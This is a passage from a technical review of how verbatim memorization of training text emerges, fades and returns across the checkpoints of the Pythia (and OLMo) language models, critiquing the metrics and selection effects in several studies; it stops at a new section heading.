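# How memorization emerges across Pythia's training checkpoints

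## What Pythia provides and how memorization is measured

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studying how such models change during training. A language model is a program that continues text, and some of its continuations copy passages from its training data word for word. Researchers call this memorization. They worry about it because a copied passage may contain somebody's address or be under copyright. It is also puzzling that a model can reproduce a passage that makes up only a tiny part of its training data. EleutherAI published the partly trained models along with the finished ones, as well as the training text and the order in which the models were trained on it, so researchers can investigate when in training a particular passage became reproducible.

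Earlier work could not study that question on a public model. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can extract training text from a finished language model by prompting it, but their work did not show when the model had memorized it. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) measured memorization during training and found that larger models memorize faster and forget less. But Tirumala's group used its own models and did not release them, according to *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the suite. Other groups therefore could not follow a specific passage through training.

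### Training, steps and checkpoints

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start out random.

Training adjusts the weights. The training program feeds in a passage and looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to the actual next token at each position. It then computes the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the positions. The value of $-\log p$ is 0 for a token predicted with certainty, 0.69 for a token at probability 0.5, and 4.6 for a token at 0.01. The program works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. The learning rate controls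 the size of these steps.

Each such update is called a step. A step uses a batch of many passages, so each passage shares its update with the rest of its batch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training and named by its step, so the step 58,000 checkpoint contains the weights after 58,000 updates. A passage's exposure is the step whose batch includes it.

### The suite

Pythia comes in eight sizes. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

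| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Layers | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | 6 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 12 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 24 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 32 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 32 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 0.00012 |

Each Pythia model is named for its total number of parameters, rounded. For most analyses, Biderman and colleagues recommend using the non-embedding count, which leaves out the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal vectors. The choice matters most for the smallest models. The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest by the totals in their names, but about 600 times as many by non-embedding count.

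Every model trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That is 2,097,152 tokens per step and 299,892,736,000 in total. The Pythia team used this batch size for all models for consistency, although it was four to eight times the standard at the time for models under a billion parameters. The order of the data is also the same for all sizes, so at any given step, all models in the same half of the suite (standard or deduplicated) have trained on the same data. At step 58,000, for example, the 70M and 12B models have trained on the same 59.4 million sequences in the same order, so the data cannot explain why one can recite a passage and the other cannot.

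Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first holds the random weights of step 0. Ten more follow at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then there is one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. In 2023, the next best suite in the Pythia team's survey offered 30. The spacing is still coarse, because the model trains on 1,024,000 sequences between neighbouring late checkpoints, and the saved weights don't show changes that appear and disappear in between. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026) addressed this problem for an early dip in performance on a sentence completion test by training a 160M model again from scratch and saving it every 50 steps through the dip.

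The learning rate changes over the run. It climbs during a warm-up at the start, and then declines along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak at step 143,000. Leaving the warm-up aside, the rate at step $s$ is roughly

$$\eta(s) \approx \eta_{\max}\left[0.1 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi s}{143{,}000}\right)\right]$$

which comes to 55 percent of the peak halfway through and about a third of it at step 95,000. So the same gradient moves the weights much further early in the run than late. This is awkward for anyone who wants to compare early with late sequences, because step number and learning rate move together and a difference could come from either.

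### The deduplicated variants

EleutherAI searched the Pile for near-identical documents using a similarity threshold of 0.87 and MinHashLSH, which compares short fingerprints of documents instead of full texts. Removing the duplicates shrank the Pile to about 207 billion tokens. The models trained on this smaller set memorize slightly less than the standard ones.

The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens by Pythia's tokenizer, so the standard models stopped before completing one full pass (one epoch). The deduplicated models trained for the same 143,000 steps on a smaller dataset, so they went through it about one and a half times. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) put the end of the first pass, after which text begins to repeat, at step 95,000 and confine their main analysis to the checkpoints up to that point.

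Dividing 207 billion tokens by 2,097,152 tokens per step puts the end of the first pass near step 98,700, later than Lesci's figure. The training configuration may explain the difference, since it lists a three-way split of the data in the proportions 969, 30 and 1. If only the first share was used for training, the first pass would end near step 95,600, close to Lesci's figure. This explanation is inferred from the configuration, and 207 billion is a rounded number. A cautious study of the deduplicated models treats step 95,000 as the limit.

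After that point the documents repeat, though not necessarily in the same sequences. EleutherAI had shuffled the documents, joined them end to end with no marker between them, and cut the stream into sequences of 2,049 tokens (2,048 inputs, plus one extra so that the last input also has a next token to predict). One sequence may hold several short documents or a slice of a long one. The cuts can fall elsewhere on the second pass, so a sentence that started one sequence may now sit in the middle of another, and a search for repeated sequences would miss the repetition. Repetition is also hard to track in the standard models, because a passage with several near-copies in the Pile comes up several times at scattered points in the run.

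### How far the control goes

Pythia allows a cleaner comparison across sizes than any earlier suite, but it has some irregularities. Lesci and colleagues left the 2.8B model out of their results because they found a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the published data order. According to the project's own description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a different number format from the rest, after a loss spike late in training. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned set of notes from 2026 that cites the project's issue tracker, the 6.9B and 12B models also started from a different kind of random initialization. The suite is still useful, but a result that rests on the 2.8B model alone, or on a jump between 2.8B and 6.9B, should be checked.

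EleutherAI replaced a preliminary version of the suite on March 31, 2023. The old version is still available under the label v0 but is best avoided. Its 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of four million tokens, so the index arithmetic in the next part of this section does not hold for them. The learning rate of its 6.9B and 12B models fell to zero.

In the original suite, all eight model sizes see the training data in the same order. A passage that appears early for one size appears early for all of them, so the suite can't show how the same model would have fared if the passage had come late. EleutherAI has since trained more runs from other random seeds, and the model card for *pythia 160m seed1* points to the shuffled index files that can be used to rebuild the data order for each of seeds 0 to 9.

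### From a sequence to its checkpoints

EleutherAI published the tokenized data together with a script that rebuilds the exact stream of batches. Anyone can therefore read out what went into the model at a given step, or start from a sequence and find its step. The arithmetic is short. Number the sequences from zero in training order and take sequence 60,000,000:

$$60{,}000{,}000 \div 1{,}024 = 58{,}593.75$$

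So 58,593 complete batches come before the sequence, and the model sees it in the next one, at step 58,594. Its position within the batch doesn't matter, because all 1,024 sequences contribute to one update. The last checkpoint before this exposure is step 58,000, and the first after it is step 59,000.

Mistakes creep in at the boundaries. If one numbers the batches from zero as well, sequence 60,000,000 belongs to batch 58,593. The dataset card that Pietro Lesci published under the account name pietrolesci gives the convention: checkpoint 1,000 has trained on batches 0 to 999, and batch 1,000 enters only later checkpoints. For batch number $b$, counted from zero, the last checkpoint before exposure is $1{,}000 \times \lfloor b/1{,}000 \rfloor$ and the first one after it is 1,000 steps later. (Below step 1,000 the extra early checkpoints allow a finer bracket.)

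In the example, the model at step 59,000 has gone through another 406 updates since the exposure, on 415,744 other sequences. If it could recite the passage right after step 58,594 but lost the ability within those updates, it would fail to recite the passage at both neighbouring checkpoints and would appear never to have memorized it. The delay also varies between sequences, from zero to 999 updates, depending only on where the exposure falls between two checkpoints.

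### Extractability and the memorization score

The usual test in Pythia research for whether a model can reproduce a training passage comes from the companion paper on memorization, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth et al., 2023). Building on Carlini's work, the paper calls a string $k$-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the $k$ tokens that come before it. The paper sets $k$ to 32 and has the model generate the next 32 tokens greedily, choosing the most probable token at each position. A sequence is 32-extractable if all 32 generated tokens match the training data.

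That is a yes-or-no test. For a graded version the same authors use the memorization score,

$$\text{score}(M,N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the training sequence, $G$ is the model's output, $M$ is the length of the prompt and $N$ is the length of the continuation (both 32 in practice). $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 where the two tokens match and 0 where they differ. The score is the share of tokens the model gets right, and a sequence is extractable exactly when its score is 1.

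One of their invented examples uses a ten-token continuation, counting the full stop. The prompt is "The patient name is", the training text continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model produces "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven tokens match, so the score is 0.7, but the three that don't match change the patient's first name, sex and country. Most of the seven are words that any fluent writer might have supplied, which is a reason to be wary of middling scores.

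Biderman and colleagues worried that the 32-token cut-off might distort their results if most of the sequences that passed the test only barely did so. They had expected the model to have a roughly constant chance of getting each next token right, which would make full matches rare. Even at 90 percent per token, only about 3 percent of continuations would be perfect ($0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$). In the 12B model, they found a spike at a score of exactly 1 that was too tall for that assumption, and concluded that the typical memorized sequence continues well past the threshold. When they required twice as many tokens to match, their comparison between model sizes was roughly the same.

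### Loss, token accuracy and n-gram overlap

Other measures can give very different results for the same text. Loss, the quantity that training minimizes, can also measure memorization, since the loss on a passage tends to fall as the model learns it. Lesci and colleagues use a closely related measure, the log-likelihood of the whole sequence (the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens). Tirumala and colleagues use token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's top choice is the true next token. N-gram overlap, a general measure of similarity between texts, counts how many of the short word runs in the training text, such as three-word runs, appear anywhere in the model's output.

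Suppose the training text continues "all visitors must sign the book before they go in", with each word counted as one token. Prompted with the words before this passage, the model produces "that all visitors must sign the book before they go", which has one extra word at the front. Suppose also that the model gave "that" a probability of 0.4 and "all" 0.3 at the first position, and that it gives each later word of the true text 0.95 when given the true words before it.

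| Measure | Text before each prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable (all 10 tokens) | the model's own output | no |
| Memorization score | the model's own output | 0 of 10 |
| Overlap in three-word runs | the model's own output | 7 of 8 |
| Token accuracy | the true text | 9 of 10 |
| Loss | the true text | 0.17 |

The memorization score for this sentence is zero, because the extra word shifts every later word one place to the right and no position matches. Measured by overlap in three-word runs, however, the model reproduced nearly all of the sentence. The loss of 0.17 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.85 per token, which most people would take as a sign that the model has more or less memorized the sentence.

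The middle column shows why the measures disagree. In greedy generation, an early error stays in the text and disrupts the predictions that follow, whereas loss and token accuracy are computed with the true text restored after every prediction, so an error affects only one position. A sequence is extractable exactly when the model's first choice is right at all 32 positions given the true text, because greedy generation then never departs from that text. Below a perfect match, token accuracy and the memorization score can differ, even though both are shares of correct tokens.

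The choice of measure matters when comparing checkpoints, because a yes-or-no measure such as extractability can change only when the most likely token changes. If exposure raises the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.3, the token becomes thirty times as likely, but extractability stays the same if another token still has a probability of 0.4. Lesci and colleagues used token accuracy, the average rank of the true token, and log-likelihood. For the 410M model, token accuracy mostly missed the immediate effect of training on a sequence, while the other two measures detected more of it. Loss cannot distinguish a memorized passage from an easy one, since a model will also give low loss to a plain list of consecutive numbers that it never trained on. Extractability has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

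Biderman and colleagues consider extractability well founded where privacy is the concern, because it corresponds to something an attacker can do. They have doubts about using it to study training dynamics, and suggest that a graded measure such as the memorization score may suit that purpose better.

### Sixty-four tokens out of 2,048

A sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 1,985 different windows of 64 tokens. Both 2023 papers tested only the first window, using tokens 1 to 32 as the prompt and tokens 33 to 64 as the continuation to be matched.

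The memorization study tests only 64 tokens per sequence to save computation. Running text through a model without updating it takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so running the whole training set through one checkpoint would take about a third as much as training the model did. For the 12B model, which took 72,300 GPU-hours to train, that is some 24,000 GPU-hours per checkpoint. The study used seven checkpoints, which together would have required more than twice the computation of training. Testing 64 tokens per sequence divides that total by 32, to about 7 percent of the training computation. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues call the choice of 32 tokens each for prompt and continuation largely arbitrary, and add that trying all reasonable combinations would take about as much computation as training all the models again.

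About 97 percent of each sequence therefore goes untested. A model could perfectly memorize a software licence that begins at token 900 without affecting the count. The opening windows are probably a fair enough sample of the Pile's text, because EleutherAI cut the stream at fixed lengths without regard to content, but they are a poor check on a particular document, since most documents begin in the middle of a sequence. Biderman and colleagues report that the 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of sequences, but this figure refers only to openings. The share of sequences with a memorized stretch anywhere must be at least as high and is presumably a good deal higher.

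Testing the opening window has the advantage of repeating the training conditions exactly, because during training the model also had to predict token 33 from only the 32 tokens before it. Later in the sequence, the model had hundreds of earlier tokens to predict from, and a 32-token prompt taken from there leaves out most of them. Tirumala and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini's group in which the amount of memorization found in finished models depended on how much context the prompt supplied. A model that fails to reproduce a passage from the middle of a sequence after a 32-token prompt may reproduce it after a 200-token one.

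## When sequences become extractable, are forgotten and return

Researchers can find out when a model memorizes a sequence by running the extractability test at successive checkpoints. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) did this with more than a million sequences on each of two models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both models became unable to reproduce many sequences they had reproduced earlier, but often could reproduce them again later. It is hard to tell how much of this is forgetting, because a single wrong token out of 32 fails the test, and some of the patterns in such studies come from how researchers chose which sequences to plot.

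### 1.2 million sequences in OLMo-7B

OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, comes in 2,418 files. Leybzon and Kervadec took the first 500 documents of at least 64 tokens from each file and kept the first 64 tokens of each document. Removing duplicates left 1,205,572 sequences. They ran the 32-token extractability test on each sequence at 112 checkpoints, spaced 5,000 steps apart from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 555,000.

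The finished model reproduced 26,423 of the sequences, or 2.19 percent. Another 18,136 were extractable at some earlier checkpoint but not at the end. Only 1,127 were extractable at every checkpoint after step 0.

Half of the 26,423 sequences first became extractable within the first 6 percent of training (about 33,000 steps). Most of these were not extractable at some later checkpoint. Leybzon and Kervadec call an unbroken run of checkpoints at which a sequence is extractable a streak. The most common number of streaks per sequence was one, but most sequences had between 15 and 20, and more than half began their last streak in the final tenth of training.

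The sequences that became extractable first were the most likely to stay extractable. At step 5,000, the first checkpoint after the randomly initialized one, the model could reproduce 3,096 sequences, and the finished model failed on only 188 of them (6.07 percent). Almost half of the 3,096 were what Leybzon and Kervadec call crystallized, meaning extractable at every checkpoint in the last 80 percent of training. The crystallized share was lower for each of the next few checkpoints and settled at around 20 percent.

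They did not have OLMo's data order, however, so they could not check whether the model had trained on a sequence before it first passed the test. By step 5,000, the model had completed less than 1 percent of its training. If the sampled documents were spread evenly over the run, it had not yet trained on most of the 3,096 sequences. In that case, it could reproduce them because their wording was predictable or because Dolma contained near-copies. Either would also explain why the model could still reproduce them later, since it would keep training on similar text.

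Leybzon and Kervadec think their sequences repeat very little, because removing duplicates shrank their sample by only 0.2 percent. This is weak evidence, since Dolma is so large that a passage with a hundred copies scattered through it would rarely appear twice in a sample of this size.

### The rise at the last checkpoint

According to their abstract, models memorize at higher rates early in training and at the very end. The evidence for the rise at the end is a plot that follows the 26,423 sequences back through training. In the first 20 percent of the run, the number that were extractable grew by an average of 666 per checkpoint. It then grew by about 87 per checkpoint until the last one, when it jumped by 4,177. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, still lists a spike at the end of training among the known facts about memorization.

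The spike comes from the choice of sequences. Leybzon and Kervadec picked the 26,423 sequences because they are extractable at the last checkpoint, so all of them pass there, while some fail at each earlier checkpoint. Suppose that 1,000 sequences each have an even chance of passing the test at any checkpoint, and that the model's memory never changes. About 500 of them pass at the last checkpoint. Of those 500, about 250 pass at each earlier checkpoint, though not the same 250 each time. A plot of the 500 would stay flat at about 250 and then double at the last checkpoint.

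Leybzon and Kervadec showed this by making the same plot for the 24,687 sequences that were extractable three quarters of the way through training. The spike moved to that checkpoint and disappeared at the next one. Their counts for the neighbouring checkpoints follow.

| At the checkpoint before | Still extractable at the next | Not extractable at the next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 17,740 | 2,225 | 19,965 |
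| Not extractable | 2,409 | 2,313 | 4,722 |
| Total | 20,149 | 4,538 | 24,687 |

The model gained 4,722 of these sequences at that checkpoint and lost 4,538 of them at the next. Leybzon and Kervadec accept that nothing sets the final checkpoint apart, although they still claim in the abstract that it is distinct.

The totals, which involve no selection, support the same conclusion. The model could reproduce 24,687 sequences at 75 percent of training and 26,423 at the end, a rise of 1,736 over about 28 checkpoints, or an average of roughly 62 per checkpoint. A real jump of 4,177 at the last checkpoint would fit these totals only if the total had first fallen by more than 2,000.

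Nearly all of the turnover consists of sequences that come and go. Of the 4,722 sequences that were extractable at the 75 percent checkpoint but not at the one before, only 129 had never been extractable. Of the 4,538 that were no longer extractable at the next checkpoint, only 102 never became extractable again. Among sequences that had also been extractable at the previous checkpoint, 89 percent remained so at the next, compared with 51 percent of the new arrivals. The memorized set therefore seems to have a stable core, plus a group near the threshold with a roughly even chance of being extractable at each new checkpoint.

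A simple calculation gives an idea of how many streaks to expect from sequences near the threshold. If a sequence passes at each of $n$ checkpoints with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of streaks is

$$p + (n-1)\,p\,(1-p)$$

With 111 checkpoints after step 0 and $p = 0.8$, that comes to about 18 streaks. So a sequence that passes at random four times out of five would have about as many streaks as Leybzon and Kervadec found for most of their sequences, even if the model learned and forgot nothing between checkpoints. The comparison is rough because real checkpoints are not independent.

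The same kind of chance variation affects two of their other results. They point out that the late start of most final streaks is a statistical artefact of selecting sequences that pass at the end. A sequence that flickers also tends to pass for the first time early on, because it has many chances to pass. Half of the final set had passed by 6 percent of training, which shows that the model could complete those sequences at least once by then, but not that it retained them from then on.

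They also conclude that the number of newly memorized sequences per checkpoint stays nearly constant while the number of forgotten ones grows, which would make forgetting the reason growth slows. Some of that increase in forgetting is unavoidable, because a model can forget only sequences it can already reproduce, and early in training there are almost none. Dividing the number of forgotten sequences by the number extractable at the previous checkpoint would be a fairer measure.

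### The repeat on Pythia-6.9B

For Pythia, Leybzon and Kervadec divided the training data into 100 segments and randomly drew 10,500 sequences of 64 tokens from each. After removing overlaps, they had 1,041,873 sequences, which they tested at 144 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps.

They report the same trends as in OLMo, but less pronounced. In their plots, the number of extractable sequences grows fast at first, then more slowly, and jumps by only several hundred at the last checkpoint. It ends at roughly 5,000, or about half a percent of the sample. The figure may be lower partly because they took stretches from anywhere in a training sequence, where a 32-token prompt supplies only part of the original context. The crystallized share is higher than in OLMo, between about 40 and 65 percent over the first ten checkpoints. They give no other numbers for Pythia and do not discuss the plots.

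The repeat was meant to test whether the learning rate could explain the OLMo results. OLMo's learning rate rises for 5,000 steps and then falls linearly to a tenth of its peak. Pythia's schedule also has warm-up and decay, but Leybzon and Kervadec state that it has neither, and on that mistaken basis they take the similar curves as a sign that the schedule matters little. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which reports experiments with the 2.8B and 6.9B models, uses a constant rate of 0.0001 and describes this as about twice the actual rate at step 80,000. The 6.9B model's peak rate is 0.00012, so the rate had clearly fallen by then.

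The two models therefore have similar schedules, so the repeat cannot rule out the learning rate as an explanation. That explanation is plausible because Lesci and colleagues estimate that the immediate effect of training on a sequence rises and falls with Pythia's cosine schedule. Selection accounts for the jump at the last checkpoint, but the fast growth early in training may well depend on the learning rate.

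Another oddity in the repeat is that Leybzon and Kervadec give the length of Pythia's training data as 131,170 iterations, while the models trained for 143,000 steps. If their sampling stopped at iteration 131,170, it left out the text from roughly the last 12,000 steps, which matters most for a claim about the end of training. They acknowledge that their curves cannot prove cause and effect, and for that reason they call their advice to place sensitive data in the middle of training tentative.

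### Loss and token accuracy early in training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used far fewer sequences but followed them with graded measures as well as the strict test. They studied six deduplicated Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B, and drew four groups of 32 sequences for each:

- recited sequences, which the finished model can reproduce and whose continuation occurs more than five times in the training data
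- recollected sequences, which it can reproduce and whose continuation occurs five times or fewer
- duplicated controls, which occur more than five times but which the finished model cannot reproduce
- ordinary controls, which occur five times or fewer and which it cannot reproduce

The memorized sequences came from the lists of 32-extractable sequences that Biderman's group published for each model. Eichin and colleagues left out code, repetitive text and text with many digits or capitals, so most of what remained was ordinary English. They used the four groups mainly to analyze gradients and build a classifier that predicts memorization, but the loss and accuracy curves are informative on their own.

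In the 1B model, the loss on recited sequences had separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized sequences, almost twice the figure for the controls. Full extractability came later, with almost half of the memorized sequences passing the strict test by the midpoint of training.

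A test that requires 32 correct tokens in a row should produce such a lag. If errors were independent, half of the sequences would pass only once the model's chance of getting each token right reached about 98 percent. In practice, errors cluster in particular sequences, so some pass much sooner than others. But the model can still learn most of a sequence early and correct the last one or two wrong tokens only late in training, which is when the sequence becomes extractable.

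Eichin and colleagues conclude that a large part of memorization happens very early, while the model is learning basic grammar. They measured grammar with BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. BLiMP accuracy first levelled off around step 10,000. They say their results contradict the finding by Tirumala's group that larger models memorize faster, but confirm that larger models forget less.

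Memory of the particular sequences can hardly explain the early separation in loss, at least in the recollected group. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has completed 0.7 percent of its training. A recollected continuation occurs at most five times in the deduplicated data, and the model goes through that data about one and a half times, so the continuation appears at most seven or eight times during training. If these appearances are spread evenly, at most about one in twenty recollected sequences has appeared by step 1,000. The low loss on the rest must have another cause, such as common phrasing or near-copies that an exact count misses. Early exposure is more plausible for recited sequences. A sequence must appear about 560 times over the full run to have appeared once, on average, by step 256, and very widely copied text may appear that often.

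The controls are also a problem, because Eichin and colleagues took them from the end of the training data, whereas the memorized sequences could come from anywhere in it. At most checkpoints, the model had already trained on many of the memorized sequences but had not yet reached the controls. Part of the growing gap between the groups may therefore reflect exposure rather than how easily the model memorizes them.

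### A strict threshold and small errors

Eichin and colleagues reran the extractability test and could not confirm 10 to 20 percent of the sequences on the published extractable list. The discrepancy was small when measured by the share of correct tokens. They attribute it to minor numerical differences between their hardware and software and those of the original study, and they question whether strict 32-extractability is a robust definition of memorization.

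Rounding can have this effect because computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, and different processors and programs round at different points. This rarely matters when one token is far more probable than the others. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which comes first, and if the wrong one does, the whole sequence fails. Another possible cause is the choice of checkpoints. The list describes the finished models at step 143,000, but the last checkpoint Eichin and colleagues evaluated was step 130,000. If they used that one for the comparison, some sequences may have changed status in the final 13,000 steps.

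The discrepancy is about as large as the losses that Leybzon and Kervadec count as forgetting. In OLMo, 18.4 percent of the sequences that were extractable at the 75 percent checkpoint failed at the next one. In Pythia, 10 to 20 percent failed when a second group repeated the test, possibly on the same weights. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the models and samples differ. Leybzon and Kervadec used the same procedure at every checkpoint, so differences in software cannot explain their result. But 5,000 steps of further training also shift the probabilities slightly, which can reverse a near-tie just as rounding can. Much of the apparent forgetting between neighbouring checkpoints may therefore involve sequences that are still memorized about as well as before. Studies of forgetting could estimate a baseline for this noise by running the test on one checkpoint at two levels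 of numerical precision, then subtract it.

Leybzon and Kervadec read through examples to check whether the model had only just missed the sequences that it later recovered. In some, the output had changed completely. One was a piece of marketing text whose continuation starts with a full stop and the words "With this, we have created a trusted client base". The model reproduced the continuation perfectly at some checkpoints and wrote about something else from the first word at others. The researchers took this as evidence that models can recover sequences they have thoroughly forgotten.

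Greedy generation can turn a tiny change in probabilities into a completely different text. Suppose the correct next token is a full stop, which has a probability of 0.41 at one checkpoint, while the word "in" has 0.40. If the two figures are swapped at the next checkpoint, the model generates "in" and has to continue from that wrong token. It may still have memorized the rest of the passage. The generated text can't show whether it has, but the loss or token accuracy on the true text could.

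Replacing the exact match with three measures of distance between texts, each with five cut-offs, did not change the curve's shape except at very loose cut-offs. So the shape does not depend on exact matching. But these measures still compare generated texts, so an early wrong token distorts them too. The plots also follow sequences chosen at the final checkpoint, so they have the same selection problem.

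### Sequences that return without further exposure

If a model can retain a sequence that fails the test, it should be possible to recover that sequence without more training on it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for such sequences, which they call latent memories, in Pythia-1B and in Amber-7B, another open model with a published data order.

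They focused on sequences that appeared only once, early in training. From the deduplicated data, they kept only text that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80 percent of its original length, which excludes number lists and repeated patterns. They also repeated the analysis after removing any sequence that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other text from the training period under study. They prompted the model with 32 tokens and measured the edit distance over the next 64, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. An extra word at the front adds only one or two errors to this measure, whereas the memorization score counts an error in every position.

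Duan and colleagues tested Pythia every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000. The distances rose and fell equally often between checkpoints, with no overall trend. They also did not spread out over time, as they would if each sequence drifted at random. An earlier version, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), found the same pattern at intervals of 1,000 steps between steps 10,000 and 20,000. Duan and colleagues infer that the first exposure fixes what the model remembers of a sequence, and that later training changes only whether the memory appears in the output.

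The steady average is weaker support for this than it seems. The model never memorized the vast majority of the sequences, so they would show no trend in any case, and they dominate the average. The model could also have forgotten a sequence soon after exposure, before the first measurement.

The experiment with noise is more convincing. Duan and colleagues picked sequences whose distance was above 50 at step 10,000 and below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step 10,000 model, added a small random number to every weight in each copy, and kept the best continuation from any copy. According to the 2024 version, the noise was about as large as the changes training makes to the weights. This recovered many of the latent sequences, and the resulting distances were similar to those of the model at step 19,000.

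Taking the best of 200 attempts makes any sequence look better remembered, so they also tested noise on sequences that the model had seen but not memorized during the period, and on sequences that it had not yet seen. Noise did not recover either group. They also sampled 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is, but this did not reliably produce the latent sequences. The loss was much lower on the latent sequences than on the other two groups, so they propose it as a simple way to detect latent memories.

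Low loss also suggests a simple explanation for the recovery. If the true token ranks at or near the top at every position, the model misses the correct continuation because of only one or two near-ties, and random noise will sometimes resolve these in favor of the true token. On this reading, latent memories are the sequences near the threshold that move in and out of the OLMo counts. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss is low because the model trained on the sequence or because the text is easy to predict. A better control would use unseen sequences with equally low loss. If noise recovered those too, recovery would not be evidence that the model remembered the sequence.

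The published examples make this a real concern. One is an automatic message directing Spanish speakers to the right Ubuntu chat channels, and another is a website's disclaimer about product claims. The 2024 version also shows a Creative Commons licence notice with an author's name, and similar wording appears with other names across the web. The model may never have seen these exact sequences again, but it very likely kept training on text much like them. Duan and colleagues also warn that a finished model may contain latent memories, although their Pythia checkpoints stop at step 43,000, less than a third of the way through training.

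*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives better evidence that traces of training data last. It tests whether one model derives from another by checking if the probabilities a model gives to training samples correlate with the samples' order in training. In the deduplicated Pythia models, the order of the data from before step 70,000 was still detectable at step 140,000 ($p \approx 2 \times 10^{-66}$). By then the models were on their second pass through the data and had seen some of the text again, but this repetition would weaken the correlation rather than create it, unless the second pass kept the order of the first. Because the test pools 40,000 samples, it does not show whether the model retains any particular one.

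Models do forget, however, even by measures without a threshold. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models trained for research on memorization, with chosen passages inserted into the training data at known points. In four of the training runs, the log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times rose until the model had seen all the insertions, then declined. Accuracy on a set of inserted paraphrases also rose and then fell. Log-likelihood changes gradually, so near-ties cannot explain the decline. Selection cannot explain it either, because the researchers chose the passages in advance and measured all of them.

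### Training steps and model sizes

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared memorization across training steps and model sizes in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*. They tested 1,000 sequences at six checkpoints, from step 20,000 to step 120,000. They scored each continuation by its overlap in n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) and counted a sequence as memorized if the score was above 0.5.

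The results depend heavily on $n$. With single tokens, all model sizes ended up at 19 to 22 percent, and the curves fluctuated in no clear order by size. With runs of five tokens, larger models such as the 6.9B reached about 3 percent, while the 160M stayed below 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from memorizing words in small models to memorizing the order of words in large ones.

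The single-token figure probably has little to do with memorization. A continuation of 32 tokens contains many common words and punctuation marks, and a fluent text on the same subject will often include half of them. The five-token results are more meaningful, but 3 percent of 1,000 sequences is only 30 cases. The margin of error is about one percentage point either way at 3 percent and about two and a half points at 20 percent. The curves are good evidence that larger models reproduce more runs of text, but much of the change from one checkpoint to the next could be due to chance.

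They also report that larger models forget more, which seems to contradict both Tirumala's group and Eichin's. The disagreement arises because Zhang and colleagues call a sequence newly forgotten if any smaller model memorized it and the current model did not. For ten-token runs, the rate of newly forgotten sequences rises from 0 percent for the 70M model to 20 percent for the 12B.

The 70M model scores zero because the suite has no smaller model. The 12B model is compared with seven smaller models, and its score includes every sequence that any of them memorized and it did not. Suppose there are 100 borderline sequences, and each model has an even chance of memorizing each one, whatever its size. The smallest model would memorize about 50, and the second-smallest would miss half of those, giving it about 25 newly forgotten sequences. Together, the seven smallest models would memorize almost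 all 100, and the eighth would miss half of those, giving it about 50. The number doubles even though all the models are equally good at memorizing. The rate of newly memorized sequences, which counts those that no smaller model memorized, falls for the same reason, from 50 to less than one in this example. In the actual data, with runs of two tokens, it falls from 31.7 to 5.7 percent.

Comparing two models at a time avoids this problem. Using this method, Zhang and colleagues find that the 410M and 1B models share 86 percent of their memorized sequences, while the 160M and 410M models share only 43 percent. But even a fair comparison between sizes does not measure forgetting, because each model is trained separately, and the 12B model cannot forget a sequence that only the 6.9B model learned.

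## Separating the effect of seeing a sequence from general learning

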